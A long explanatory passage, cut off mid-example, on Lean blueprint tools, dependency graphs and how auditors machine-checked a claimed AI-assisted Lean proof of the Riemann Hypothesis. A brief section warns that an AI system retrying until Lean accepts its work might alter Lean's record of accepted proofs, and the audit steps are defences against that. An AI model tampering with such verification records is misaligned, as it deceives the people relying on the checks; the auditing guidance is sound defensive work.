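The border of a node shows the state of its statement, and the fill shows the state of its proof.

| Part | Default colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Border | Orange | The author has marked the text as not ready |
| Border | Blue | Everything the statement uses is in Lean, so someone can write the statement |
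| Border | Green | The statement is in Lean |
| Border | Dark green | The node is in Mathlib |
| Fill | Blue | Everything the proof uses has a formal statement, so someone can write the proof |
| Fill | Green | The proof is in Lean |
| Fill | Light green | The definition is in Lean |
| Fill | Dark green | The proof is in Lean, and so is everything it depends on |

The tool determines the blue statuses by checking whether the nodes listed in `\uses` are marked `\leanok`. A node becomes ready to prove when its prerequisites have formal statements, even if none of them has a proof, so contributors can work on a theorem and its lemmas at the same time.

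For the same reason, an ordinary green node may depend on unproved ones. Suppose a team has formalized the whole toy proof except the proof of D, the lemma that gives the factor 8. D has a green border and a blue fill. B, C, E and F are dark green. G is ordinary green because its own proof is finished but its premise D is unproved. In terms of the composition principle, the team has proved that G holds if D does.

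The website also puts a checkmark beside finished theorems. Massot explains the rule in a discussion that Brodbelt opened in *Customizing leanblueprint* (2025). The checkmark appears if the statement has `\leanok` and its proof, if there is one, has it too. The nodes that the proof uses don't affect the checkmark.

Some Lean users found this surprising. Han (2023) asked in *CFP* how to improve the tool, and the discussion turned to what green should mean. Yaël Dillies explained that contributors often finish a proof before its prerequisites, either because a prerequisite is hard or because someone writes the corollaries of a big theorem first. Dillies said that if green required all of a node's prerequisites to be complete, the Fermat node would never turn green during Kevin Buzzard's five-year grant. Terence Tao asked for an additional colour, "really green", for formalized nodes whose dependencies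 are all formalized too. Massot (2024) announced the darker shade a few weeks later in *blueprint changes*.

### How large to make a node

Massot considers it crucial that someone divide the project into pieces, state the results and review contributions. A good piece has a statement that makes sense on its own. Tao needed a simple, self-contained lemma near the end of his first blueprint project, and Johan Commelin supplied it within minutes. Another lemma was much larger and took more effort, but it also needed nothing else from the project. Easy pieces are useful even when an expert could merge them into a larger one, because new contributors learn by working on them.

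Large nodes also hide progress. An author can attach several Lean lemmas to one node, but as Tao pointed out, `\leanok` records only yes or no, so it cannot show that three of four lemmas are finished. A reader who wants to check a few steps must likewise either check the whole node or leave it as an assumption.

Very small nodes make the graph hard to read, especially when many of them use the same definition. Tao removed some links to core definitions, such as entropy, because they cluttered the picture. Massot's 2024 update made this unnecessary by leaving redundant links out of the drawing. G uses A both directly and through B, so the drawing can show only the path through B. This simplified picture is fine for planning but incomplete for a local check, because a reader of G needs the definition in A and the drawing has no arrow from A to G. The reader can take the list of dependencies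 from `\uses`, or the author can switch the simplification off.

The informal proof also has to contain an argument. The tool's documentation illustrates the markup with a proof consisting only of the claim that the theorem obviously follows from earlier work, then advises authors to include more detail. Utensil Song, who adapted the tool for Lean 4, observed in Han's discussion that many blueprint proofs are empty, sometimes because the author thought the step too obvious or went straight to the Lean code and never came back to the text. A node with an empty proof still helps with planning, but readers who don't read Lean have no argument to check.

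### Why authors list dependencies separately

In his 2025 talk, Massot described a recurring proposal to build the graph from the `\ref` cross-references already in mathematical papers, instead of asking authors to type `\uses`. He rejects it because it would lose precision, and experience suggests that the extra typing takes negligible effort.

A dependency graph built from `\ref` would miss most links to definitions, because authors use definitions constantly but hardly ever cite them by number. It would also contain links that aren't dependencies. Commelin's example is a sentence that introduces a result in complex analysis and promises to prove its p-adic analogue in a later proposition. The result does not use that proposition, and if the proposition uses the result, counting the reference as a dependency creates a circle. Tao and Commelin favoured a tool that suggests links from references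 and lets the author decide whether to keep them. Mario Carneiro added that authors would need a way to reject a suggestion permanently so that it didn't keep coming back.

One condition of the composition principle is that there are no circular dependencies, but in December 2023 leanblueprint did not check for them. Massot said a check would be easy to add. Lean rejects circular proofs, so finished code cannot follow the blueprint's links if they form a circle. But a circular plan could waste months of work before the code exists.

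### When one graph is too large

Massot wrote that by 2025 the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem was too large for a single graph, and that he was still working on a better solution. The earlier Liquid Tensor Experiment used two graphs. The tool can draw a separate graph for each chapter or section, which Massot recommended in Han's discussion, arguing that nobody can read the labels in a huge graph without a 50-inch screen.

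Dillies objected that separate graphs lose the links between them, and preferred one graph with a switch to show or hide each chapter. Drawing every combination of visible chapters in advance would take 2ⁿ graphs for n chapters. Song suggested shrinking a hidden chapter to a single node, but warned that graphs whose layout changes when nodes disappear are tiring to navigate.

Dillies's objection matters more to someone checking a proof than to someone planning one. If a proof in chapter 5 uses a lemma from chapter 2 and the chapter 5 graph omits that lemma, the proof appears to depend on fewer results than it does. The `\uses` list still contains the lemma, but a reader who relies on the graph will miss it. Splitting the graph works best where few dependencies run between the parts, and where the lemmas involved in those dependencies are drawn in both graphs.

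### Three projects

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze issued a challenge to formally prove a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid" vector spaces. A group of Lean users completed the formal proof in July 2022. Massot says that this project, sphere eversion and an earlier project on perfectoid spaces all helped lead to his tool.

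Tao's project was much faster. In November 2023 he started formalizing a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which he had written with Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. The conjecture concerns a non-empty set A of n-bit strings, which are added position by position, ignoring carries. *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, on GitHub, states that if the set of all sums of two members of A is at most K times as large as A, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subspace no larger than A. By 6 December, Han was citing Tao's project among those completed with a blueprint.

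Tao wrote most of the blueprint before most of the Lean code. He started from a template with three dummy lemmas and rewrote the argument by hand. About halfway through, he realized he could paste in large parts of the paper and edit them, which was much faster. Tao (2023) calls writing and maintaining the blueprint just as important as the formalization. He could write the blueprint alone because the proof was fairly short and elementary. In a larger project, he expects the blueprint and the code to progress together, with a sizeable group writing the blueprint.

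The blueprint kept growing after the main theorem was done. Reservoir's *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* describes a completed second stage covering several consequences of the theorem and an argument by Jyun-Jie Liao that lowers the exponent 12. The team then started on further extensions. Each extension added unfinished nodes to a graph that had been entirely green, so Tao wanted a colour to show at a glance that the original theorem was still fully proved.

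The Carleson project concerns the convergence of Fourier series, which represent a function as a sum of waves. Carleson's theorem says that for a large class of functions the series converges to the function at almost every point. The team published its detailed blueprint as a separate paper. *How to (actually) prove it*, a blog post that replays blueprints from their version histories, describes a few bursts of activity that each added many theorems to this one, while the number of nodes not yet ready to state kept rising. Most of the proofs came in the later stages. Tao's blueprint also grew in bursts, and contributors then worked through the new material.

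In the replays of the sphere eversion blueprint, by contrast, clusters of finished nodes appeared first and the links between them came later. The Fermat graph was disconnected for most of its history, which suggests that its authors were still deciding how to divide the proof. These are one observer's impressions from watching animations, and the timelines include only changes to the blueprint, so they omit periods when people were writing Lean code. The replays do show that a blueprint changes throughout a project, which gives it many chances to stop matching the code.

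### How the graph drifts from the code

In leanblueprint, the author writes every link and status mark by hand. The tool draws the graph from the LaTeX files and does not inspect the Lean proofs. If a contributor finishes a proof but forgets to add `\leanok`, the node still looks unfinished. It is worse for readers when someone changes a definition and puts `sorry` back into a proof while repairing it, because the node stays green until someone removes `\leanok`.

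Renaming a Lean theorem can also put the blueprint out of date, because its `\lean` command then points to a name that no longer exists. The Lean 3 version of the tool caught these dead links, but a quick adaptation to Lean 4 lost the check. The current tool's `checkdecls` command confirms that every Lean name in the blueprint exists in the project or in a library it uses, but it does not check whether a theorem's statement has changed.

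Links become outdated when the formal proof uses a different argument from the informal one. For example, G has another proof that uses only B and C. A number that is neither even nor a multiple of 3 leaves remainder 1, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 or 23 when divided by 24, and the square of each of these leaves remainder 1. If a Lean contributor chose that proof, the blueprint would still list D, E and F, which the formal proof would not need.

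A missing link can do more damage because the tool computes the colours from the links. Suppose again that D has no proof. If the author left `lem:eight` out of G's list, every listed premise would be complete and the tool would turn G dark green, the colour that is supposed to rule out unproved dependencies. Tao acknowledged this limitation when he asked for the colour, saying it would show what "blueprint thinks" is proved.

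### LeanArchitect's remedy

Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026), in *LeanArchitect*, present a Lean package that takes links and status marks from the code. It works alongside leanblueprint, which still draws the graph and builds the website. The author attaches an annotation to each Lean theorem or definition that should be a node. Here are nodes D and G, with the other lemmas left out:

```lean
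@[blueprint "lem:eight"
  (statement := /-- If $n$ is odd, 8 divides $n^2 - 1$. -/)]
theorem eight_dvd (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry

@[blueprint "thm:twentyfour"
  (statement := /-- If $p$ is a prime greater than 3,
    24 divides $p^2 - 1$. -/)]
theorem twentyfour_dvd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 3 < p) :
    24 ∣ p ^ 2 - 1 := by
  have h8 := eight_dvd p (prime_odd p hp h)
  have h3 := three_dvd p (not_three p hp h)
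  exact combine (p ^ 2 - 1) h8 h3
```

The package first looks at what each declaration uses. It takes the links for G's statement from the formal statement and the links for G's proof from the finished formal proof. This finds `eight_dvd` and the other four lemmas without anyone listing them. It also finds any library lemmas that Lean's automation applied without the author naming them. One of the paper's examples is a proof by induction that a + b = b + a. The code for the zero case only calls the simplifier, a tool that rewrites expressions using known equations, but the package still finds the lemma about adding zero that the simplifier used.

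The search stops when it reaches another annotated declaration, but continues through an unannotated one to the declarations it uses. If G's proof used an unannotated helper that used D, the graph would link G directly to D.

LeanArchitect also uses the search to set the status marks, giving a proof `\leanok` unless the search reaches `sorry`. D's own proof is `sorry`, so D gets no mark. G gets one because the search stops at D and doesn't reach the `sorry` in D's proof. This matches the usual meaning of ordinary green, a finished proof that may depend on unfinished lemmas. If D had no annotation, the search would pass through it, find the `sorry` and leave G unmarked. The nearest annotated nodes that rely on a `sorry` therefore never get the mark, even if the `sorry` is in a helper lemma that doesn't appear in the graph.

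Last, the package writes this information out as LaTeX. The author puts a one-line command in the blueprint where the node should appear, and the package replaces it with the statement, the informal proof, the links and the status marks. It also marks annotated theorems from Mathlib as Mathlib nodes.

LeanArchitect cannot infer the dependencies of an unfinished proof, because `sorry` does not use the lemmas the finished proof will need. It therefore adds `sorry_using`, a version that takes a list of the lemmas the author expects to use. Authors can also add links or exclude inferred ones by hand, and can still make mistakes when they do. A node that exists only in the informal text needs hand-written links until someone creates its Lean declaration.

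Automatic marks also record less about statements than the old ones were meant to. Tao explained in Han's discussion that `\leanok` on a statement meant it was satisfactory and not a placeholder. LeanArchitect marks a statement as done when its dependencies contain no `sorry`, so the mark doesn't show that anyone has judged the statement's meaning. Carneiro had suggested a separate "provisional" tag for statements that nobody has approved yet, and projects that use automatic marks still need something like it.

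The package does not compare the informal proof with the formal one either. If a contributor replaces G's proof with the argument from remainders, the links change immediately, but the text still describes factors of 8 and 3 until someone rewrites it. The author can at least see the mismatch, because the text is next to the code and refers to lemmas that the graph no longer shows.

### What the conversions found

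Zhu and colleagues tested a conversion script on five projects: Carleson, Brownian Motion, Infinity Cosmos, Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Prime Number Theorem project that Alex Kontorovich and Tao lead. The script moves the text of each formalized node into the Lean code as an annotation. By default, it discards the hand-written links of nodes marked `\leanok` so that the package can infer them instead. The script handled most nodes automatically.

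The new graphs differed from the old ones. The Carleson blueprint contained a theorem that nothing in the code used, because the formal proof relied on a closely related one. In Brownian Motion, a missing link made a lemma about covering numbers look unused. Some theorems that were in Mathlib were not marked as such. Infinity Cosmos had links and status marks only on statements, not on proofs.

These results confirm that blueprints had drifted from the code even in careful projects, including Carleson with its detailed blueprint. Zhu and colleagues give examples of each problem but don't count them, so we cannot estimate how many links in a typical hand-kept blueprint are wrong. The problems affect the map of the proof rather than the proof itself, so an unused theorem in the Carleson graph does not make the formal proof of Carleson's theorem any less valid.

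The Prime Number Theorem project adopted LeanArchitect permanently in January 2026. It already kept its informal text in comments inside the Lean files, but contributors still typed the links and marks by hand. The conversion took Zhu and colleagues about a day. The main disruption was that contributors with unfinished changes had to update them to the new format.

*ci action overview* quotes Tao on a different kind of error, which the inferred graph helped him find in the same month. The graph showed no links between the final theorems on Erdős problem 392, which concerns ways of writing n! as a product, and the lemmas that were supposed to prove them. An AI system had supplied the proofs, which were suspiciously short. When Tao looked more closely, he found that the statement he had asked for, which contained "at least", was trivial and needed none of the lemmas. The formal proofs were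 valid, so Lean reported no error. A hand-kept graph would probably have hidden the problem too, because its author would have typed in the planned links. An inferred graph exposes this kind of error only if someone knows which links to expect, and here those were the links to the lemmas prepared for the proof.

### Where the text should live

LeanArchitect keeps text and code in the same file, a design choice that Massot describes as disputed. The advantages he lists are less switching between files and better suggestions from AI coding assistants. Kontorovich noticed that these assistants often produce the right Lean statement when its LaTeX version is directly above the cursor. The disadvantages Massot lists are that contributors who don't write Lean find the arrangement harder and that editors support it poorly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, noting that LaTeX inside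 a Lean file gets no colouring or live feedback. For new projects, they suggest a compromise in which mathematicians first write a conventional LaTeX blueprint with hand-typed links, and Lean programmers replace each node with an annotated declaration once they have stated that node in Lean.

leanprover's *Verso Blueprint* (2026) goes further and replaces LaTeX as the main format. Verso is a document system written in Lean, and leanprover is the organization that develops both. An author writes the nodes in a Verso document and connects them to Lean in one of three ways: by including the code in the document, by annotating a theorem elsewhere, or by naming an existing declaration. The package computes each node's progress from the linked code, including any `sorry`. Nodes can also carry an owner and a priority, which leanblueprint users usually track elsewhere.

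| Tool | Where authors write node text | Where links come from | Where proof status comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| leanblueprint | LaTeX files | `\uses` commands typed by hand | `\leanok` typed by hand |
| LeanArchitect | Annotations in Lean files | Lean code, with manual additions and exclusions | Lean code |
| Verso Blueprint | Verso documents | References that authors place in the text | Linked Lean code |

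In Verso Blueprint, a `uses` reference can appear in the text as "Theorem 4", so one command can replace both `\uses` and `\ref`. This makes it harder to change the informal argument and forget to update the link. It does not help when the Lean proof takes a different route from the informal one, because leanprover promises to track progress automatically but does not mention inferring links from proofs.

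Projects that move from LaTeX can attach the original source to each Verso node, but the website doesn't display it. The node then has two informal versions of its statement. If someone corrects only one, readers of the website can't see the mismatch.

### Why the full graph is too fine to read

A program could also extract every dependency in the code, not just those between nodes the author chose. The resulting graph would be accurate but almost unreadable. D's formal statement, `8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1`, is short, but its full graph includes the definitions of natural numbers, numerals, powers, subtraction and divisibility, along with the declarations that define each symbol for natural numbers. The proof adds every lemma that Lean's automation used. The full graph doesn't distinguish a proof's main idea from trivial facts, such as that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged.

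In Song's experience, automatically generated graphs usually become messy beyond a few dozen nodes unless someone groups them into a hierarchy. Eric Wieser's graph of the imports between Mathlib's files is large, so it lets users highlight parts of it. LeanArchitect instead includes only the declarations that a person has chosen to annotate, and takes the links between them from the code.

That choice also determines how much code lies behind each link. If an author annotates only the main theorem and two definitions, the graph is correct and has three nodes, but thousands of unannotated lemmas may lie between them. Checking the theorem locally would then require reading all of those lemmas. Software can search the full graph to count the unannotated declarations behind each node, and the author should split any node that has several thousand.

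## Running the machine checks on a finished Lean proof

Unannotated lemmas make an argument hard to follow, but an auditor who only wants to know whether the theorem has a valid proof can leave them all to the kernel. The auditor still has to confirm that the kernel checked every step and that the theorem it accepted is the intended one.

Auditors had to rely on machine checks for Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he made with Claude and released on 20 November 2026, because he published only the Lean code. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. This function encodes how the primes are distributed. The code also proves four theorems about the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which play the same role for primes in arithmetic progressions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann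 Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code has 175,187 files, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. It runs to 17,374,215 lines, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

In an interview recorded before the announcement, Leonardo de Moura explained how he would check such a proof. According to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, he would confirm that the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, run several different kernels on the proof, and see whether they agree. In practice, auditors need a few more steps, because a finished Lean project can be misleading in several ways.

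### Why a successful build is not enough

Lean users rarely write out every inference. They call tactics, small programs that look for a proof and produce a proof term, which records every inference. The kernel then checks the term. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this design a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics, since the kernel checks a term the same way regardless of who or what produced it.

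Lean is also a general programming language, and a file can run programs while Lean compiles it. Such a program could alter Lean's record of what the kernel has accepted. The risk is small in a project whose members know each other. It grows when an AI system has written more code than anyone can read, because a system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its work might stumble on a way to alter the record without being asked to.

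### From the build to the axiom list

The auditor starts by compiling the whole project in a sandbox, which cuts the code off from the network and the rest of the machine. Compiling rules out broken code, and the sandbox stops a hostile file from tampering with the auditor's other tools. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that the project's files must specify the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib so that other people can compile the same code.

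The build also has to cover the right files, because it provides no evidence about a file it skips. Washburn (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum for independent confirmation that a project built without axioms or `sorry`. Another user looked into files the project had labelled "quarantined" and reported many errors.

Alpöge's archive compiled without errors. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* says that dozens of people built it independently and obtained the same proof file. The first day's checks left one gap, which a second build in a sandbox closed by producing exactly the same export of the proof, according to Maier. One module (a Lean code file) compiled slightly differently from build to build, but this did not change the proof.

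The next step is to compare the library files with the official ones. An altered copy of Mathlib could define `RiemannHypothesis` as a trivial statement. The project would still compile, its last line would look right, and the kernel would accept the proof. For Alpöge's proof, the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

The auditor then asks Lean which axioms the theorem depends on. For the toy theorem, with the proof of lemma D still missing, the command `#print axioms twentyfour_dvd` might produce this:

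```
'twentyfour_dvd' depends on axioms:
  [propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Three of these are Lean's standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty collection, and `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when Lean groups them. The fourth, `sorryAx`, appears if the proof or anything it depends on uses `sorry`. The list therefore shows any missing proofs and any unproved assumptions that an author has added as axioms. Alpöge's five theorems use only the three standard axioms.

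A longer list means the result is conditional. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to Dedekind zeta functions, which generalize the zeta function to larger number systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check the next day confirmed the build and found exactly three external axioms, all of which Axiom Math had declared. These axioms stand for published theorems that the code does not prove, so a person still has to check that each one matches its theorem.

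The auditor also searches the source text for `sorry`, new axioms and ways around the kernel. One setting makes Lean skip the kernel check, and one tactic runs compiled code and accepts the result, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. The search can catch problems that the axiom list misses, because Lean computes that list from its own record of the build, which hostile code could have changed. But the search can also miss a forbidden word if a program assembles it from harmless-looking pieces. The search of Alpöge's files found no `sorry`, new axioms or ways around the kernel. Maier notes that some of the code uses tactics that skip the usual checks in Lean's front end, which processes code before it reaches the kernel. The kernel is then the only check on what those tactics produce.

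### Replaying the proof and changing the kernel

A replay sends every declaration in the compiled files through the kernel again. It catches any theorem that hostile code added to a compiled file and the kernel had not accepted. Lean replays one module at a time and takes the imported modules as given, so each replay is a local check in which the nodes are whole files. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 replays for Alpöge's project. Because Lean does not allow circular imports, the composition principle implies that these replays together cover everything the project adds to Mathlib.

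Replaying a proof with the same kernel repeats any mistakes that kernel makes. The auditor therefore exports the theorem and all the declarations it depends on to a data file, then checks the file with kernels written by other people. Nothing in the file can run, so this also protects the check from hostile source code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checks on such an export.

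Four other kernels accepted Alpöge's proof: nanoda, written in Rust; lean4lean, written in Lean; and con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how he ran nanoda himself at the University of Waterloo to check the 1,484,729 declarations that the five theorems depend on. That number is larger than the archive's lemma count because it includes definitions and library material.

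### Comparator and the challenge file

A kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted, so the last step is to compare the proved theorem with a reference statement. Lean's tool for this is Comparator.

The auditor, or anyone else who doesn't depend on the proof's success, writes the reference statement in a challenge file. For the toy theorem it would be:

```lean
import Mathlib

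theorem twentyfour_dvd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 3 < p) :
    24 ∣ p ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry
```

The `sorry` is deliberate, since the file only has to state the theorem. Comparator builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox and exports both. It then looks for a theorem with the same name in the solution and compares the two statements and all the definitions they depend on. It checks that the solution uses only the axioms the auditor permits. Finally, it sends the solution's proof to the kernel.

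Comparator compares the compiled statements, because identical text can have different meanings. A solution file could redefine the symbol ∣ so that `a ∣ b` is true for all numbers. Its theorem would then match the challenge letter for letter but be trivial to prove. The compiled statements would refer to different definitions, so Comparator would reject the solution.

A challenge file also lets people read a few lines and the library definitions behind them, instead of searching 175,187 files for the final theorem and tracing its notation. The file doesn't depend on any particular proof, so people can use it to test every later attempt at the same theorem.

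The reference statement for the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported it as part of a project on the zeta function, about twenty months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody can have worded it to suit his proof. Mathlib's definition is essentially this:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ), riemannZeta s = 0 →
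    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and excluding the point 1, where the function has no finite value. Comparator can confirm that Alpöge proved this statement about `riemannZeta` as defined in Lean. People had to read the definitions to decide whether they match the classical ones, and Maier reports that members of the community did so.

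The auditors also tested the statement through one of its consequences, Robin's inequality. It says that, for every whole number n above 5040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, but a reader can understand it without knowing what the zeta function is. Combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization of the equivalence produced a proof of the inequality, which passed a full Comparator run. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been accidentally trivial, it could hardly have led to this result.

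### The first two days, and a shorter proof

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his results, logs and the exported proof on a verification page, and members of the Lean community set up a separate repository for a Comparator run. The table shows the status of the checks of the original proof on 22 November. The run times are from Sutherland's checks, as HeadTopics reports them.

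| Check | State on 22 November |
|---|---|
| Full compile, and a second build in a sandbox | Finished without errors |
| Lean's kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| lean4lean, one module at a time | Accepted all of them; five first hit a limit on computing steps and passed when Sutherland raised it |
| nanoda, on the export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche, on the export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
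| con-ron, on the export | Accepted |
| Comparison of the five statements | Passed in two separate tools |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels, on the full export | Still running |
| Kernel stages of the official Comparator run | Still running |

By then the Lean and Mathlib communities had published a joint statement, on 21 November, endorsed by the two organizations that support Lean and its library. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* lists the four points they had checked: that the formal statement of the problem is right, that the code compiles, that the proved theorem is the expected one, and that the proof is valid. They declared "full confidence" in the result. Mint's account names Lean's official kernel among the checkers they used. This presumably refers to the module-by-module replay, since that kernel had not finished checking the full export a day later.

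Their confidence was reasonable. The unfinished kernel runs would repeat work that Lean's kernel had already done one module at a time, and that other kernels had done on the export. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero". But Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London also had good reason to wait for the Comparator run. When several people run separate checks with separate tools, someone has to confirm that they all checked the same file and the same theorem. Comparator does this in a single run. The volunteers had run into some of the practical problems of combining checks. For example, some checkers bundled with a newer version of Lean could not read the older export.

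On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a shorter, rewritten proof in two editions: a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems, with identical statements. Rubinstein's team compiled the compact edition's 794 modules, replayed them and ran Comparator in the mode that uses every available checker. After five hours, Comparator reported that the five theorems matched the challenge file and that six kernels had accepted the proof. These were the default and paranoid versions of Lean's own kernel and the four independent kernels that had accepted the original. The Waterloo computers don't allow Comparator's sandbox, so this run went without it, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. Since 26 November, therefore, confidence in the Riemann Hypothesis has not depended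 on whether the original 17 million lines ever complete a Comparator run.

Rubinstein ran his checks of the original proof with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model helped to write the proof. The verdict comes from the kernels, so this connection is a less serious objection than it would be if the verdict were Claude's opinion. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that other people can repeat the runs without Claude, and Sutherland's results are separate evidence.

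### Why sampling steps adds nothing about validity

The kernels have already checked, more strictly than a person could, that each of Alpöge's 819,000 lemmas follows from the facts it uses. If an auditor now has mathematicians repeat this check on 1,000 randomly chosen lemmas, any objection most likely means that the mathematician has misread the lemma.

The other explanation is a kernel bug, and sampling is a poor way to find one. If a single lemma relied on a bug, a random sample of 1,000 lemmas would have about a 0.12% chance of including it, and the reader would still have to notice the problem. An independent kernel without the bug would always reject that lemma, and con-leche read the whole export in less time than a person needs to read a page of mathematics. Running another kernel is therefore a better way to check validity than adding more readers.

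Any remaining doubt about the result concerns the trusted base: the kernels, the axioms, the definitions, the final statement, the programs that pass the proof to the kernels, and the hardware used for the checks. This is much less to examine than 17 million lines, and most of it is the same for every Lean proof, so examining it benefits all of them. People may still want to sample the steps for other reasons, such as comparing an informal account with the code, but acceptance by the kernels can't replace their judgement there.

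### Kernel bugs and what agreement is worth

A bug in a kernel can be very serious, because in ordinary logic a single contradiction implies every statement. If a kernel can be made to accept a proof that 0 = 1, it will also accept short proofs of both the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation.

One typical kernel bug is a failure to enforce one of the many conditions in the rules for introducing new types of object. Others come from code that makes the kernel faster. Lean's kernel passes large multiplications to ordinary arithmetic routines instead of working them out from the definition of a natural number, and a mistake in handling one unusual case could make a false equation pass. Kernels also store earlier results for reuse, and may retrieve one in a context where it no longer holds.

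Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, but argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in one written in another language. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* claims that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Unrelated bugs would not be enough, because all of them would have to let through the same false proof. But the claim leaves out the final statement, which could be wrong even if every kernel worked perfectly.

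Suppose, for illustration, that each of four kernels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four accept it is one in a trillion. If there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that all four share a flaw that makes them accept the proof, the combined risk rises to about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, and adding a fifth kernel with the same flaw would not reduce it.

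Different Lean kernels could plausibly share flaws. They all implement the same logic, so a mistake in that logic would affect every one of them. Someone who writes a new kernel and finds the documentation unclear may also look at how an existing kernel handles the case and copy its error. Writing the new kernel in a different programming language protects against programming slips, but not against a misunderstanding that both programmers share. Agreement between kernels is therefore most valuable when their developers worked separately and chose different designs.

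The formal proofs behind con-leche and con-ron address this problem directly, because they are about what the checkers can accept and do not rely on comparison with other programs. They also need assumptions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker for that logic never accepts a contradiction must assume something more. An auditor must also trust whatever checked that proof and the compiler that turned the checker into a running program.

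A kernel bug is now very unlikely to have let an error through in Alpöge's proof. The bug would have to affect Lean's kernel and four others, two of which have soundness proofs, and still affect the proof after a rewrite that removed more than 99% of the code. The rewrite is weaker evidence than another kernel would be, because Sernau's team worked from the original and could have copied a faulty step. But it leaves much less code to search if anyone suspects one.

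### A verified proof that nobody could explain

When the kernels accepted the proof, nobody could explain it from end to end, not even Alpöge, according to Maier. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. He also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which many reports repeated. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that he called this a joke three days later and acknowledged that the code contained many unnecessary developments. A kernel accepts unnecessary steps as long as each inference is valid.

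Mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth. In the interviews recorded before the announcement, de Moura called it a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first, and suggested that researchers could split it up and study the parts. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that no one could read would not count as a proof for him.

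Rubinstein's guide to the argument, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, was far less complete than the Lean proof. The 265-page version of 22 November derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Readers can therefore see exactly what the written account still lacks, though the Lean proof has no such gaps.

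More accounts followed within two weeks, all in prose that the kernels did not check. Root.cz mentions two reconstructions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, prepared with much help from AI systems; neither had yet had a full independent human review. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on 2 December setting out the central mechanism, drawing on Sernau's shorter proof and Rubinstein's guide.

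## Checking that formal statements say what was meant

The kernels that accepted Alpöge's proof could not check whether Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` is the hypothesis that Riemann had in mind, because a kernel's input includes no informal statements. People therefore have to judge statement fidelity, that is, whether a formal statement means the same as its informal counterpart.

A program could compare the formal statement with a second formal version, but then someone has to decide whether the second version is right. Chow (2025), in *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, makes this argument about the word "group". Mathematicians can formalize groups in Lean, in set theory or in other systems, but proving that the versions agree takes yet another formal system, which someone again has to choose. Buzzard replied that theorems about groups don't depend on these details of formalization. Chow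 accepts that people seldom dispute whether a particular formalization captures a concept, and he proposes a practical standard, which is that any correct proof or disproof of the informal statement should carry over to the formal one. Many faulty formal statements fail that standard because of a simple mistake.

### Two slips that a kernel accepts

Suppose the author of the toy theorem writes out the definition of a prime by hand and forgets that 1 is also a divisor:

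```lean
theorem twentyfour_dvd (p : ℕ) (h : 3 < p)
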